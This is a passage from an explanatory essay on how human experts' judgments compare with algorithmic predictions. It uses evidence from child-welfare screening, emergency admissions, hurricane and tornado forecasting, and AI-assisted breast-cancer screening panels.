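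The screeners seem to have used the score while continuing to check it against other evidence. After the tool arrived, they still investigated about 45% of calls overall, but the rate for calls that deserved the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71%. Their siding with the corrected score over the wrong one would not be enough to show that they used the score, because a screener who never looked at it but read the family's records carefully would have done the same.

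This is a favourable case for human judgment. The screeners could see the correct records, which included information missing from the model's input. They had also learned the job before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. An operator is in a similar position if they can read the gauge beside a frozen flow meter, but not if they have only the faulty reading on the control-room screen.

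A more recent experiment shows why ignoring a score should be distinguished from correcting it. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) worked with a selective American university that showed its admissions officers a score for each of 19,545 applications. They built two similarly accurate models, which put more than 70% of applicants in different score bands, and randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. A higher score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers were therefore hard to mislead, but this doesn't show that they knew better than either model. Ignoring the scores would have produced the same result, and there is no agreed right answer about whom a university should admit.

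### A test for private information

What is needed is a test that can detect private information even in people who do worse than the model overall. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised one. They begin with a simple example of how a poor forecaster can still be useful. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two quantities and some chance variation:

Y = X + U + chance.

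The model has the exact value of X and no data on U. The expert sees both, but she registers only whether each is positive or negative, and she is inconsistent. Her forecasts can easily be less accurate than the model's, yet they still contain some information about U that no analysis of X could provide.

The test works on records of past cases that include the model's inputs, the expert's prediction and the outcome:

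1. Find pairs of cases in which the model's inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it comes up heads, swap the expert's two predictions, so that each case gets the prediction she made for the other.
3. Count the expert's errors in the shuffled records.
4. Repeat the shuffling many times, say 1,000, and see how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones.

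If the expert has no useful information beyond the model's inputs, X, then shuffling her predictions between cases that look identical in X won't systematically make her less accurate. If her real predictions are more accurate than nearly all the shuffled ones, she must have been telling apart cases that X does not distinguish. The test measures evidence against the hypothesis that her prediction and the outcome are independent given X.

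Alur and colleagues applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The 2024 study of the Glasgow-Blatchford Score drew on the same group. They treated a physician's decision to admit as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days or come back to hospital after being sent home. The physicians admitted 86% of the patients, although only about 42% had such an outcome. Their sensitivity was 99% and their specificity 24%. Admitting everyone with a Glasgow-Blatchford score above 1 would have been arguably better, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 33%.

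The physicians passed the test anyway. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, they had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome, so swapping the decisions would change the number of errors. The physicians had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome in 42 of these 44 pairs. Physicians with no extra information would have done so in about 22. None of the 1,000 shuffles did as well as the real decisions.

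Passing the test doesn't mean that only a human could have the extra information. For example, the score leaves out whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. A physician can ask, but a hospital could also record the answer and add it to the formula. The 44 pairs are a small share of the 1,000, so the test provides little evidence about how useful the information is in practice.

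The method's results are harder to interpret when a decision affects the outcome, because a good outcome might then come from the decision itself rather than from foresight. This was a modest problem in the bleeding study, because a specialist, not the emergency physician, usually decided on urgent treatment. It is a larger problem in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which adapts the test to college advisers who choose which students to help. Advice is supposed to change how students do, so a link between advice and later results could mean that the advisers chose the right students or that advice works. The paper therefore treats such a link as necessary for expert targeting, but not as proof of it. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the findings, about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on context that the algorithm lacked.

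### Finding the cases where people help

Knowing that physicians have useful information somewhere doesn't tell a hospital when to listen to them. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a way to find out. They choose a class of models that someone could realistically use, such as all short decision trees, and sort past cases into groups within which no model in the class can predict the outcome much better than a constant guess. Formally, for every model *f* in the class, the covariance between *f*(X) and the outcome Y within the group is at most some small number α in size. The models have then contributed nearly all they can, and any remaining link between the person's predictions and the outcomes is a gain. If the person's prediction is Ŷ, and the analyst fits the best straight line from Ŷ to Y within the group, then

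error with the person + 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2α,

where "error" is the average squared error. The more closely the person's predictions follow the outcomes within a group, the more they improve on the best model. If there is no link, the fitted line is flat and the method ignores the person.

One study compared eight algorithms with three radiologists at detecting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. But all eight algorithms gave a positive result for 148 patients, almost 30% of the total. Among these patients, one radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the healthy ones while identifying 84% of those with a collapsed lung.

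This is weaker evidence for private information than it first appears. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, which the algorithms also had. The "correct" answers were the majority vote of five other radiologists, who may share the three radiologists' habits. The algorithms missed no true cases in the group, while this radiologist missed 16% of them, so anyone who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm might still prefer the algorithms. The example shows that the method can find a group where people add something, but whether they should make the decision also depends on how misses are weighed against false alarms.

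For the bleeding patients, the same approach produced seven groups, far fewer than the 669 sets of patients with identical inputs. The physicians' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups. When Alur and colleagues added the decisions to the estimates for 724 patients set aside for testing, the average squared error fell from 0.144 to 0.136, a change too small to distinguish from chance. A hospital that only wants to lower its average error gains little from asking the physicians about every patient.

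A hospital may gain more by consulting physicians selectively. For each group of patients, it could admit everybody, discharge everybody or let the physician decide. Under one such policy, physicians decided cases in only one of the seven groups. The policy admitted 97.4% of the patients who had a bad outcome and 53.6% of those who didn't, whereas physicians deciding every case admitted about 99% and 76%. In 1,000 similar patients, the policy would avoid roughly 130 unnecessary admissions but miss about seven more patients who needed to stay. It would be the better choice if missing a patient is less than about 19 times as bad as admitting one unnecessarily.

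## How have weather forecasters fared when they departed from their models?

Weather forecasters have overridden models every day for decades. Their record is easier to score than a bail judge's because a forecast doesn't change a hurricane's course, so researchers can compare the official forecast with each model's forecast for the same storm at the same hour.

The National Hurricane Center in Miami forecasts storms in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, describe its routine. Every six hours, forecasters issue a new forecast of the storm's position and strongest winds for up to five days ahead. A cycle that begins at 12:00 Universal Time ends with an official forecast at 15:00. In those three hours, the forecaster compares the latest observations with the models' output, which meteorologists call guidance. The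 12:00 run of the main American global model, the GFS, isn't ready until about 16:00, so the forecaster uses the 06:00 run. Software shifts that older forecast to start from the storm's observed position and winds. The official forecast may then stay close to the guidance or depart from all of it.

The word "guidance" reflects how forecasters have seen their job. *The Future of Humans in an Increasingly Automated Forecast Process* (Stuart, Market and colleagues, 2006) summarised a 2004 meeting of up to 200 meteorologists, many of whom were uneasy about forecasting without people. One proposal was for forecasters to work like airline pilots, who let the aircraft fly itself and step in at critical times. To do this, forecasters must be able to tell which times are critical.

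### What forecasters added to older models

There was some evidence that forecasters could improve on their models. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, examined forecasts from the American centre that predicts rain and temperature nationwide. They scored rain forecasts by dividing the hits by the total of hits, misses and false alarms. For an inch or more of rain within a day, the forecasters scored 20% to 40% better than two American models over two decades, and 5% to 15% better than the leading European one. At its past rate of improvement, the GFS, one of the American models, would have needed about 13 years to catch up with the forecasters.

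For maximum temperatures, the forecasters' average error was 4% to 5% smaller than that of the standard American guidance, even when the guidance came out four hours after their own forecast. Small changes to the guidance reduced the error by about 5%. Forecasters rarely changed it by 8°F or more, but when they did, they usually moved it in the right direction and reduced the error by about 15%. This is what one would expect if they made large changes only when they had decisive information that the guidance lacked.

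The forecasters did not beat the best guidance, however. That came from ensembles, which combine many model runs, after software had corrected them for their usual errors. For temperature, the software kept a running average of the model's error at each place:

new correction = 0.98 × old correction + 0.02 × latest error.

If a model is always 3°F too cold in some valley, the correction gradually approaches 3°F. With this simple adjustment, the European ensemble was more accurate than the forecasters five to seven days ahead. A corrected ensemble for rain did about as well as the forecasters, even for rainfall of three inches or more, and was ready about an hour before their deadline.

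Part of the forecasters' improvement on the models, then, probably came from knowing the models' usual errors, which a formula can also learn. The 15% gain from large changes is also less impressive than it looks, because Novak and colleagues measured it against the standard guidance, and the best ensemble might have made some of the same changes. They pointed out that automatic corrections work well for recurring errors but badly for unusual weather, which has few past cases to learn from. They advised forecasters to start from the best guidance and change it only when highly confident.

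The same thing has since happened with an AI model. The European forecasting centre's AIFS badly underestimates the winds in hurricanes, so a forecaster who raised its figures by hand would nearly always have been right. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent spend a few hours building a correction from the model's past errors. On Atlantic and eastern Pacific storms from 2025 held back for testing, the correction cut the average error from 35.3 knots to 11.0, compared with 10.7 for the official forecasts.

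### Google DeepMind against the official forecast

In 2025 the National Hurricane Center used AI models in its daily work for the first time. Cangialosi and colleagues compared the official forecasts with those of Google DeepMind's model for the same cases. The table shows the average errors in track (in nautical miles, each about 1.15 ordinary miles) and in maximum wind (in knots, or nautical miles per hour).

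| Hours ahead | 12 | 24 | 48 | 72 | 96 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, official | 20.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic track, DeepMind | 19.6 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Eastern Pacific track, official | 18.0 | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific track, DeepMind | 18.3 | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind, official | 6.1 | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
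| Atlantic wind, DeepMind | 7.1 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, official | 5.4 | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
| Eastern Pacific wind, DeepMind | 6.3 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |

DeepMind's model predicted where storms would go better than the human forecasters' official forecast did. Its error was 18% smaller three days ahead in the Atlantic and 27% smaller four days ahead in the eastern Pacific. The official forecast was slightly better at five days in the Atlantic, though that comparison included only 59 forecasts. The two were about equally accurate on wind in the Atlantic, and the official forecast was better at every lead time in the eastern Pacific. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett said that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but the centre's own figures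 for track in 2025 contradict this.

Unlike the clinicians in Meehl's contests, the forecasters could see much of the guidance before they decided, including, for most of the season, a time-shifted version of DeepMind's forecast. Their departures from DeepMind's track, whether towards other models or their own view, made their track forecasts worse on average at most lead times than if they had copied it. That doesn't make the departures foolish, because the model was new and had no record in live use, and picking the best of a dozen models is much easier once the season is over.

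By 2026 the forecasters had a year's record to go on, but the gap remained. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre. DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones at five days, while their wind errors were about the same. Most of this evidence comes from the Pacific, where the model had already done best at long range. Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) reports ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific in 2026 and one in the Atlantic.

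Forecasters also have a reason not to follow the best model too closely. A forecast that swings back and forth every six hours is hard to use for planning an evacuation, so the centre accepts some loss of accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in 2026, DeepMind's track had a smaller average error than the official track but jumped from run to run. The official track moved gradually east, and Franklin thought it reached the right path sooner.

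Human forecasters may still have an edge during rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues found that between 2023 and 2025, official forecasts caught more of these episodes than the models available at the time, and also scored better once false alarms were counted. In the 2025 cases that Allen and colleagues examined, the official forecasts were off by 20.1 knots and DeepMind's by 23.8, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly all of the error came from forecasting winds that were too weak, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

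### Hurricane Otis, hour by hour

Hurricane Otis, which struck Acapulco in October 2023, is an extreme example. When it formed on 22 October, none of the global models predicted it would intensify rapidly, and many predicted it would die out off the Mexican coast, according to *Kunyu* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model.

At 4 a.m. US Central time on 24 October, Otis was a tropical storm with winds of about 55 knots, in line with analysts' estimates from cloud patterns in satellite images. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 8* (2023) predicted 75 knots by 1 a.m. the next day. This forecast was at the high end of the model guidance, partly because a statistical index put the chance of rapid strengthening at about one in four.

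By 10 a.m. the clouds looked better organised. Satellite estimates of the wind speed ranged from 55 to 65 knots, and the forecaster settled on 60. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Otis Discussion Number 9* (2023) raised the predicted peak to 80 knots, a hurricane of the weakest category, noting that this was already above most of the models. The forecaster was right to predict a stronger storm than they did. An Air Force aircraft was due to reach the storm that afternoon.

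The plane flew into the eye at about 2 p.m., and Pasch (2023) announced winds of 110 miles per hour, or about 95 knots, in *Hurricane Otis Tropical Cyclone Update*. By the second pass an hour later, the pressure in the eye had dropped another 10 millibars. At 4 p.m. the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 10* (2023) put the winds at 110 knots, well above the satellite estimates, and predicted a Category 4 hurricane with winds of 120 knots, which was still higher than the models' predictions.

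Otis exceeded that forecast too. At 7 p.m., Blake (2023) estimated its winds at 125 knots in *Hurricane Otis Special Discussion Number 11* and predicted they would reach 140 knots, which is Category 5. Otis had reached that strength by 10 p.m., when Blake (2023) reported in *Hurricane Otis Discussion Number 12* that its winds had risen 95 knots in 24 hours and described a "nightmare scenario" for southern Mexico. FOX Weather's *Hurricane Otis makes historic Category 5 landfall in Mexico near Acapulco* reported at the time that the storm came ashore near Acapulco at about 1:25 a.m. with winds of 165 miles per hour (about 145 knots). At least 52 people died.

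The 10 a.m. forecast had given 70 knots for 7 p.m., which was 55 knots too low after nine hours. That error was about ten times the average for a 12-hour forecast in that ocean in 2025. The forecaster's reading of the clouds had justified going above the models, but the forecast was still far too low. The centre's director, Michael Brennan, said in FOX Weather's *How did Hurricane Otis' record intensification catch advanced forecast models by surprise?* that the speed of the strengthening "wasn't really apparent in the satellite imagery".

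The aircraft measured how strong Otis was at that moment, so the forecasters no longer had to infer its strength from clouds or give much weight to a model's figure for it. But even with the right starting point, the 4 p.m. forecast for 1 a.m. was about 25 knots too low. An observation can correct a model's estimate of present conditions even where people are no better than the model at predicting the future. Similarly, an operator who sees gas jetting from a flange knows there is a leak now, but that doesn't make her better at predicting which compressor will fail next month.

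### Giving the model the observation

The models still lagged behind the storm at 4 p.m., partly because of when they were run. Under the centre's routine, the newest GFS run the forecaster could use had started at 7 a.m., seven hours before the aircraft reached the eye. Software could adjust that run to match the storm's current winds, but the run had started from a much weaker Otis.

Weather services deal with this kind of conflict through data assimilation, which means feeding new observations into the model's starting conditions. A model can't simply start from observations, because they leave large gaps and contain errors of their own. So the software takes the previous run's short forecast for the present moment and moves it towards what the instruments measured. For a single quantity, the textbook rule is

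new estimate = forecast + K × (observation − forecast), where K = F² / (F² + O²).

*F* is the forecast's typical error and *O* is the observation's. Suppose the forecast for a storm's current wind is 65 knots with a typical error of 15, and an aircraft measures 110 knots with a typical error of 5. Then K is 225/250, or 0.9, and the new estimate is 105.5 knots. If the aircraft's typical error were also 15 knots, K would be 0.5 and the estimate would be halfway between them. This is Bayes' rule again, applied to a quantity with a range of values instead of a yes or no. Real systems do this for millions of quantities at once, and a reading in one place also adjusts the estimates nearby.

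Under this rule, forecasters don't have to choose between the observation and the model, because the next run starts from a blend of the two. But they must track which observations the model has already used. Raising the forecast because of the aircraft's report makes sense while the latest run predates the flight. Once a run includes the report, raising the forecast again for the same reason counts the evidence twice.

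Many assimilation systems reject readings that are too far from the forecast, to guard against broken instruments. In the example, the gap is 45 knots, nearly three times what one would expect from the two error figures, so a strict filter might reject the most important measurement of the day. A model may also be unable to represent what the aircraft found. The strongest winds in Otis covered a very small area, and Allen and colleagues explain that the AIFS grid, with points about a quarter of a degree apart, is too coarse for the core of a hurricane.

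Still, the centre's forecast record suggests that extra observations help. From 2021 to 2025, its Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate at all lead times when US coastal watches or warnings were in force. Cangialosi and colleagues attribute this to the additional data collected then, especially by aircraft. They say the data help the forecaster directly and also improve the models through assimilation. This is plausible, although storms near the US coast may be easier to predict for other reasons.

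AI may shorten the delay. *Huracan* (2025) describes a system that assimilates observations as well as forecasting from them. It does the assimilation in a single model step, orders of magnitude faster than the European centre's ensemble system. Its developers trained it to reproduce a historical record that a conventional model helped create, so it will have learned some of that model's errors.

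### When a spotter reports a tornado

Forecasters have no time for another model run before issuing a tornado warning, so they watch radar, which measures the wind inside a storm but often not near the ground. The beam tilts upward and the Earth curves away beneath it, so at a distance of 100 kilometres even the lowest beam passes about 1.5 kilometres above the ground. Radar can show strong rotation with no tornado underneath, and it can miss a small tornado below the beam. Volunteer spotters trained by the US National Weather Service report some of what the radar can't detect.

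Some spotters' reports are wrong. Ragged low cloud, smoke or a distant shaft of rain can look like a funnel, particularly to someone who expects one. Suppose 20 of every 100 storms with a certain radar pattern produce a tornado. Spotters report 12 of those 20, and also report a tornado in 4 of the other 80 storms. Then 12 of 16 reports are right, so a report raises the estimated risk from 20% to 75%. But if spotters have seen the same radar picture on their phones and become quicker to interpret a dark cloud as a funnel, they might make 16 false reports instead of 4. Then 12 of 28 reports would be right, and the estimated risk after a report would be 43%.

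The forecaster should conclude less from a lack of reports at night, when spotters can see less. With the first set of figures, the risk when nobody reports a tornado is 8/84, or just under 10%. If spotters at night saw only 2 of the 20 tornadoes and made no false reports, the risk without a report would be 18/98, or about 18%, close to the original 20%.

A spotter's report is harder to weigh when radar shows little sign of a tornado. If only one such storm in 1,000 produces a tornado, a report with the first set of error rates raises the risk to about 1.2%. The forecaster can ask exactly what the spotter saw. Debris whirling at ground level is much stronger evidence than a dark shape under a cloud, because it has few other causes. Modern radar can sometimes detect debris lifted by a tornado, which gives the forecaster a largely independent check.

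### How forecasters decide which models to trust

A forecaster deciding whether to depart from a model needs to know how reliable it is in the current weather. Remes, Køltzow and colleagues (2026), in *Forecaster perspectives on model quality and verification at the Norwegian Meteorological Institute*, asked 50 forecasters about this in workshops in Tromsø, Bergen and Oslo. Their most important source was their own experience on shift, where they repeatedly compare the models with what happens. They also relied on conversations with colleagues, training sessions, and published statistics.

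The participants wrote types of weather on sticky notes and placed each note on a board according to how well they thought the models predicted that weather and how sure they were. They were confident in their judgement on 81% of the notes. They rated the models poorly on 60%, and tended to be surer of these ratings than of the favourable ones. Several of their complaints match errors that the institute's own statistics show, such as predicting temperatures that are too high on cold winter nights.

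The forecasters' confidence is weak evidence because the workshops recorded opinions without testing them against outcomes. The forecasters were fairly sure that the models handle fog badly, but fog is hard to verify systematically. The selective memory that Grove and Meehl suspected in clinicians would also produce a board with more confident criticism than confident praise. Model developers and verification specialists ran the workshops, which may have influenced the answers.

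Before trusting AI forecasts as much as conventional ones, the forecasters in Bergen and Oslo wanted proof that the AI matched observations at least as well, including case studies of extreme weather, and clear information about its training data. They also wanted to run it beside the existing models for at least 6 to 12 months. That is a reasonable trial for everyday weather, but it may be much too short for rare dangers. A forecaster who tested a hurricane model in the Atlantic throughout 2026 could have checked it against only one hurricane.

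The forecasters were less interested in average scores than in results for particular situations. One wanted to be able to look up how the models had performed in similar weather. With such a tool, a forecaster could check whether a suspicion about today's run reflects a known weakness, which the developers could correct for everyone, or something new. To find out whether forecasters add anything beyond spotting known weaknesses, the institute could apply the test for private information to its archive by comparing the changes they made on days when the guidance was nearly identical.

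## What happens when radiologists and an AI disagree about a mammogram?

The forecasters who tracked Otis had a measurement that no model run had used yet. In breast screening, the radiologist and the AI usually work from the same mammogram, so they mostly disagree about how to read it.

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. Screening programmes regularly offer mammograms to women without symptoms, to find cancers while they are easier to treat. The British National Health Service (NHS) invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years. Most programmes outside the United States use double reading, in which two trained readers examine each mammogram and each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel makes the final decision, which is called arbitration. Some centres also use arbitration when both readers want a recall, to avoid unnecessary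 recalls.

Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, so it is tempting to replace one of the two readers of each mammogram with an AI. The panel then has to settle disagreements between the other reader and the AI. It often has images from earlier screening rounds, which the AI systems in the two British studies below did not use.

### What panels in London did with the AI's flags

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied the records of 45,602 women from two London centres. One arm used the decisions the two original readers had made years before, and the other replaced the second reader with an AI system made by Google. Whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, a pair of readers from a group of 22 settled the case. There were 8,732 arbitrations. The pair looked at the mammogram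 and any earlier images, then at the first readers' notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas, and agreed on a decision.

These decisions affected nobody's care, and the researchers already knew which women had received a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. The original screening had found 352 of the cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, which cause symptoms between a clear screen and the next one. The other 235 were next-round cancers, which the following screen found three years later. An AI that flags interval or next-round cancers could in principle bring the diagnosis forward by months or years.

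The table shows the percentage of each kind of cancer that at least one reader flagged before arbitration and the percentage that the panel then recalled. The last row gives the specificity.

| | Two people, before | Two people, after | Person and AI, before | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected cancers | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
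| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100% is true by definition, because a cancer only counts as screen-detected if one of the original readers flagged it. The rows for interval and next-round cancers are more informative. Before arbitration, 124 of these 371 cancers had a flag in the AI arm, compared with 51 in the arm with two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 31 and 21. Across all three kinds of cancer, the AI arm had 70 more cancers flagged than the human arm before arbitration and nine more after it. The difference of nine could be due to chance.

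In the AI arm, the panels also spared about 3,900 women without cancer a needless recall. Only about one in 15 of the cases they arbitrated across both arms involved cancer. The final result met the study's standard for being no worse than two human readers, and reading time fell by an estimated 36% at one centre and 44% at the other, even though there were more cases to arbitrate.

A companion study shows how much arbitration panels affect cancer detection. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested the same AI on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS services. The AI flagged 54.1% of the women who had cancer within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human readers, with similar specificity. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the AI raised the number of cancers detected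 before arbitration by 18% to 20%. When real panels ruled on the cases in London, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women.

### Was the AI right about the cancers that the panels dismissed?

The panels overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer: 13 with screen-detected cancers, 28 with interval cancers and 52 with next-round cancers. The AI may not have found all of these cancers, because a flag counts as correct if the woman had cancer, even if the AI flagged her because of something harmless elsewhere in the same breast or in the other breast.

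Experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those 84, the AI had not boxed the cancer correctly. A panel that looked inside the box and saw nothing suspicious was probably right about that spot, so the AI can hardly be credited with detecting the cancer in these cases. Similarly, an alarm that sends an operator to the wrong compressor while another one is leaking is correct that there is a leak that night, but gives her no good reason to believe it.

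In 24 of the other 48 cases, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. In 20, it had marked the cancer but also drawn boxes elsewhere. The last four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one and missed another. So the panels' clearest mistakes are the 24 cases where the AI marked only the cancer. False boxes averaged 1.27 per woman among the 93, compared with 0.12 among women without cancer, and they may have made the correct boxes less convincing. The system also showed no scores, so a panel couldn't tell a strong suspicion from a weak one.

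Other studies have found the same problem with location. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI flagged 25% of interval cancers but marked the precise lesion in only 58% of those, so it located about one in seven. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* tested a different AI on a three-dimensional form of mammography. That AI marked 16 of 46 interval cancers in the right place and 11 in the wrong place. Radiologists who knew about the cancers reviewed the same images and judged that 19 of the 46 had been truly negative at screening, so a panel could not fairly be blamed for dismissing those.

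An AI flag in the wrong place may still indicate that a woman is at higher risk. In the London study, the panels dismissed the AI's flags for 2,400 women, of whom 93 (3.9%) had cancer within 39 months. The published figures imply a rate of about 0.7% among the other women in the AI arm who were not called back. A flag was therefore associated with a higher risk of cancer even after a panel had dismissed it. Some of that added risk may reflect breasts in which cancer was likely to develop, rather than tumours that anyone could have found that day.

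Whether 3.9% is high enough for a recall depends, as with the gas leak, on how bad each kind of mistake is. Recalling all 2,400 women would have meant about 25 needless recalls for each woman with cancer, so it would be worthwhile only if missing a cancer is more than 25 times as bad as a needless recall. If further tests would find the cancer only where the AI had marked it correctly, the ratio is closer to 44 to one. In the AI arm, the panels recalled four women without cancer for each woman with it. Always following the AI would have greatly changed what the NHS counts as a reason for recall.

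It isn't clear how the panels could have picked out the right flags among the 2,400. They said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of all the cases they arbitrated in the AI arm. Only one of the 22 readers had used such a system before. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 21 who replied said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options, and 12 said it raised too many alarms about calcifications, the specks of calcium that often appear in healthy breasts.

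### Do panels trust a colleague more than the AI?

The London panels worked on old cases, but in ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in Stockholm, the radiologists' decisions determined which women were recalled. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes how two radiologists and an AI made by the company Lunit independently examined the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case and decided whether to recall her. During the discussion, they could see the AI's score for the examination, along with an outline and a score for each suspicious area.

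One radiologist and the AI together flagged 261 women who turned out to have cancer, while the two radiologists flagged 250. In an analysis published in March 2025, the trial's researchers then examined how flags from different sources were treated in the discussions. The first two columns below come from *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, and the third is their product.

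| Who flagged the woman | Recalled | Had cancer, of those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 women flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panels recalled women three times as often when only one radiologist had flagged them as when only the AI had. But the women recalled after an AI flag were more than six times as likely to have cancer. The pattern was similar when two of the three readers agreed. When both radiologists had flagged a woman and the AI had not, the panels usually recalled her, but only one in 40 of the women recalled had cancer. When the AI and one radiologist agreed, the panels recalled fewer women, and one in four of them had cancer.

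The radiologists' agreement with each other was weak evidence because they tend to make the same errors, like two operators who both smell gas from the plant next door. Karin Dembrower, who led the trial at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital, said on the hospital's website that radiologists tend to agree with one another and see the same things.

The 22% covers only the women the panels recalled after a flag from the AI alone, so it doesn't show whether they should have recalled more of the women in that group. Of 1,000 women flagged only by the AI, the panel recalls 46 and finds ten cancers. That is 22%, however many of the 954 women it sends home have cancer. If two of them do, the panel has chosen very well, because recalling the rest would mean 952 needless recalls to find two cancers. If 50 of them do, the women it sent home had a risk of 5.2%, which is higher than the 3.4% among those it recalled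 because of one radiologist.

A panel that recalls only the most obvious cases will always have a high success rate. The bail studies had the same selective labels problem. Dembrower's team acknowledged that the signs the AI picks up may be less obvious to a radiologist, which could also explain the low recall rate. The panel might have been willing to believe the AI and still have found nothing to investigate.

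It is also uncertain whether readers are more likely to dismiss a flag because it comes from a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers dismissed 13 cancers that an AI had correctly flagged, seven when they knew who the first reader was and six when they didn't.

Whether the Stockholm panels underused the AI depends on how many cancers later appeared among the women they sent home. The trial's researchers planned to count these once enough time had passed, but they do not appear to have published the results yet. The nearest substitute is London's 3.9%, which suggests that panels miss some cancers when they reject an AI's flags. However, that figure comes from a different AI and includes cancers diagnosed over 39 months, many of which further tests might not have found at the time.

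Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study Shows Elevated Future Breast Cancer Risk*, reports on a Korean study with a longer follow-up. Researchers later ran the mammograms of 82,899 women through Lunit's software. Women flagged by the AI but cleared by the radiologist were 2.3 times as likely to develop breast cancer over the next five years as women cleared by both. When the radiologist was suspicious but the AI was not, the risk was only 15% higher.

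This is evidence that AI flags contain information that radiologists miss, but the two figures can't be compared fairly because women with a suspicious reading from a radiologist would normally have had further tests, which would have found some cancers at once and left fewer for later. The women were also young for screening, with an average age of 43, and most had dense breasts, in which tumours are harder to see. Even among women with dense breasts flagged only by the AI, about 98% did not develop cancer within five years.

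### A second look in Aberdeen

The GEMINI study in Aberdeen, Scotland, isolated the disagreements more cleanly. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*) hid the AI's results while the centre screened 10,889 women in the usual way, including arbitration. They revealed a result only if the AI had flagged a woman for recall and the centre had decided not to recall her. Two or three senior readers then looked again, with instructions to recall women even for subtle changes that might be cancer.

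This happened for 1,345 women, about one in eight. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the second look added about 10%. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive, and three of the other four were high-grade growths that had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue. One in five of the extra recalls found a cancer, about the same rate as for the centre's routine recalls.

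Four of the 11 women's cases had already gone through arbitration. In each, a human reader had been suspicious, a colleague had decided against a recall, and the AI's flag reopened the case. The flag was useful even though the suspicion wasn't new, because it supported the first reader's suspicion with a different way of assessing the mammogram.

The senior readers dismissed most flags quickly. They spent less than 30 seconds on 848 of them and recalled seven of those women, three of whom had cancer. They spent more than two minutes on 16 cases and recalled five. De Vries and colleagues take the speed as a sign that senior readers were able and willing to overrule the AI. The readers were certainly willing, but we won't know how often they were right until data are available on interval cancers over the following three years.

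Aberdeen's panels recalled 4.1% of the women they reviewed because of the AI, close to Stockholm's 4.6%. A German study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of what happens when panels recall more. It added an AI to double reading for 15,356 women. The AI sent 861 extra cases to the panel, which recalled 149 (17%) and found ten more cancers. That is 12 cancers per 1,000 extra cases, compared with eight in Aberdeen and ten in Stockholm.

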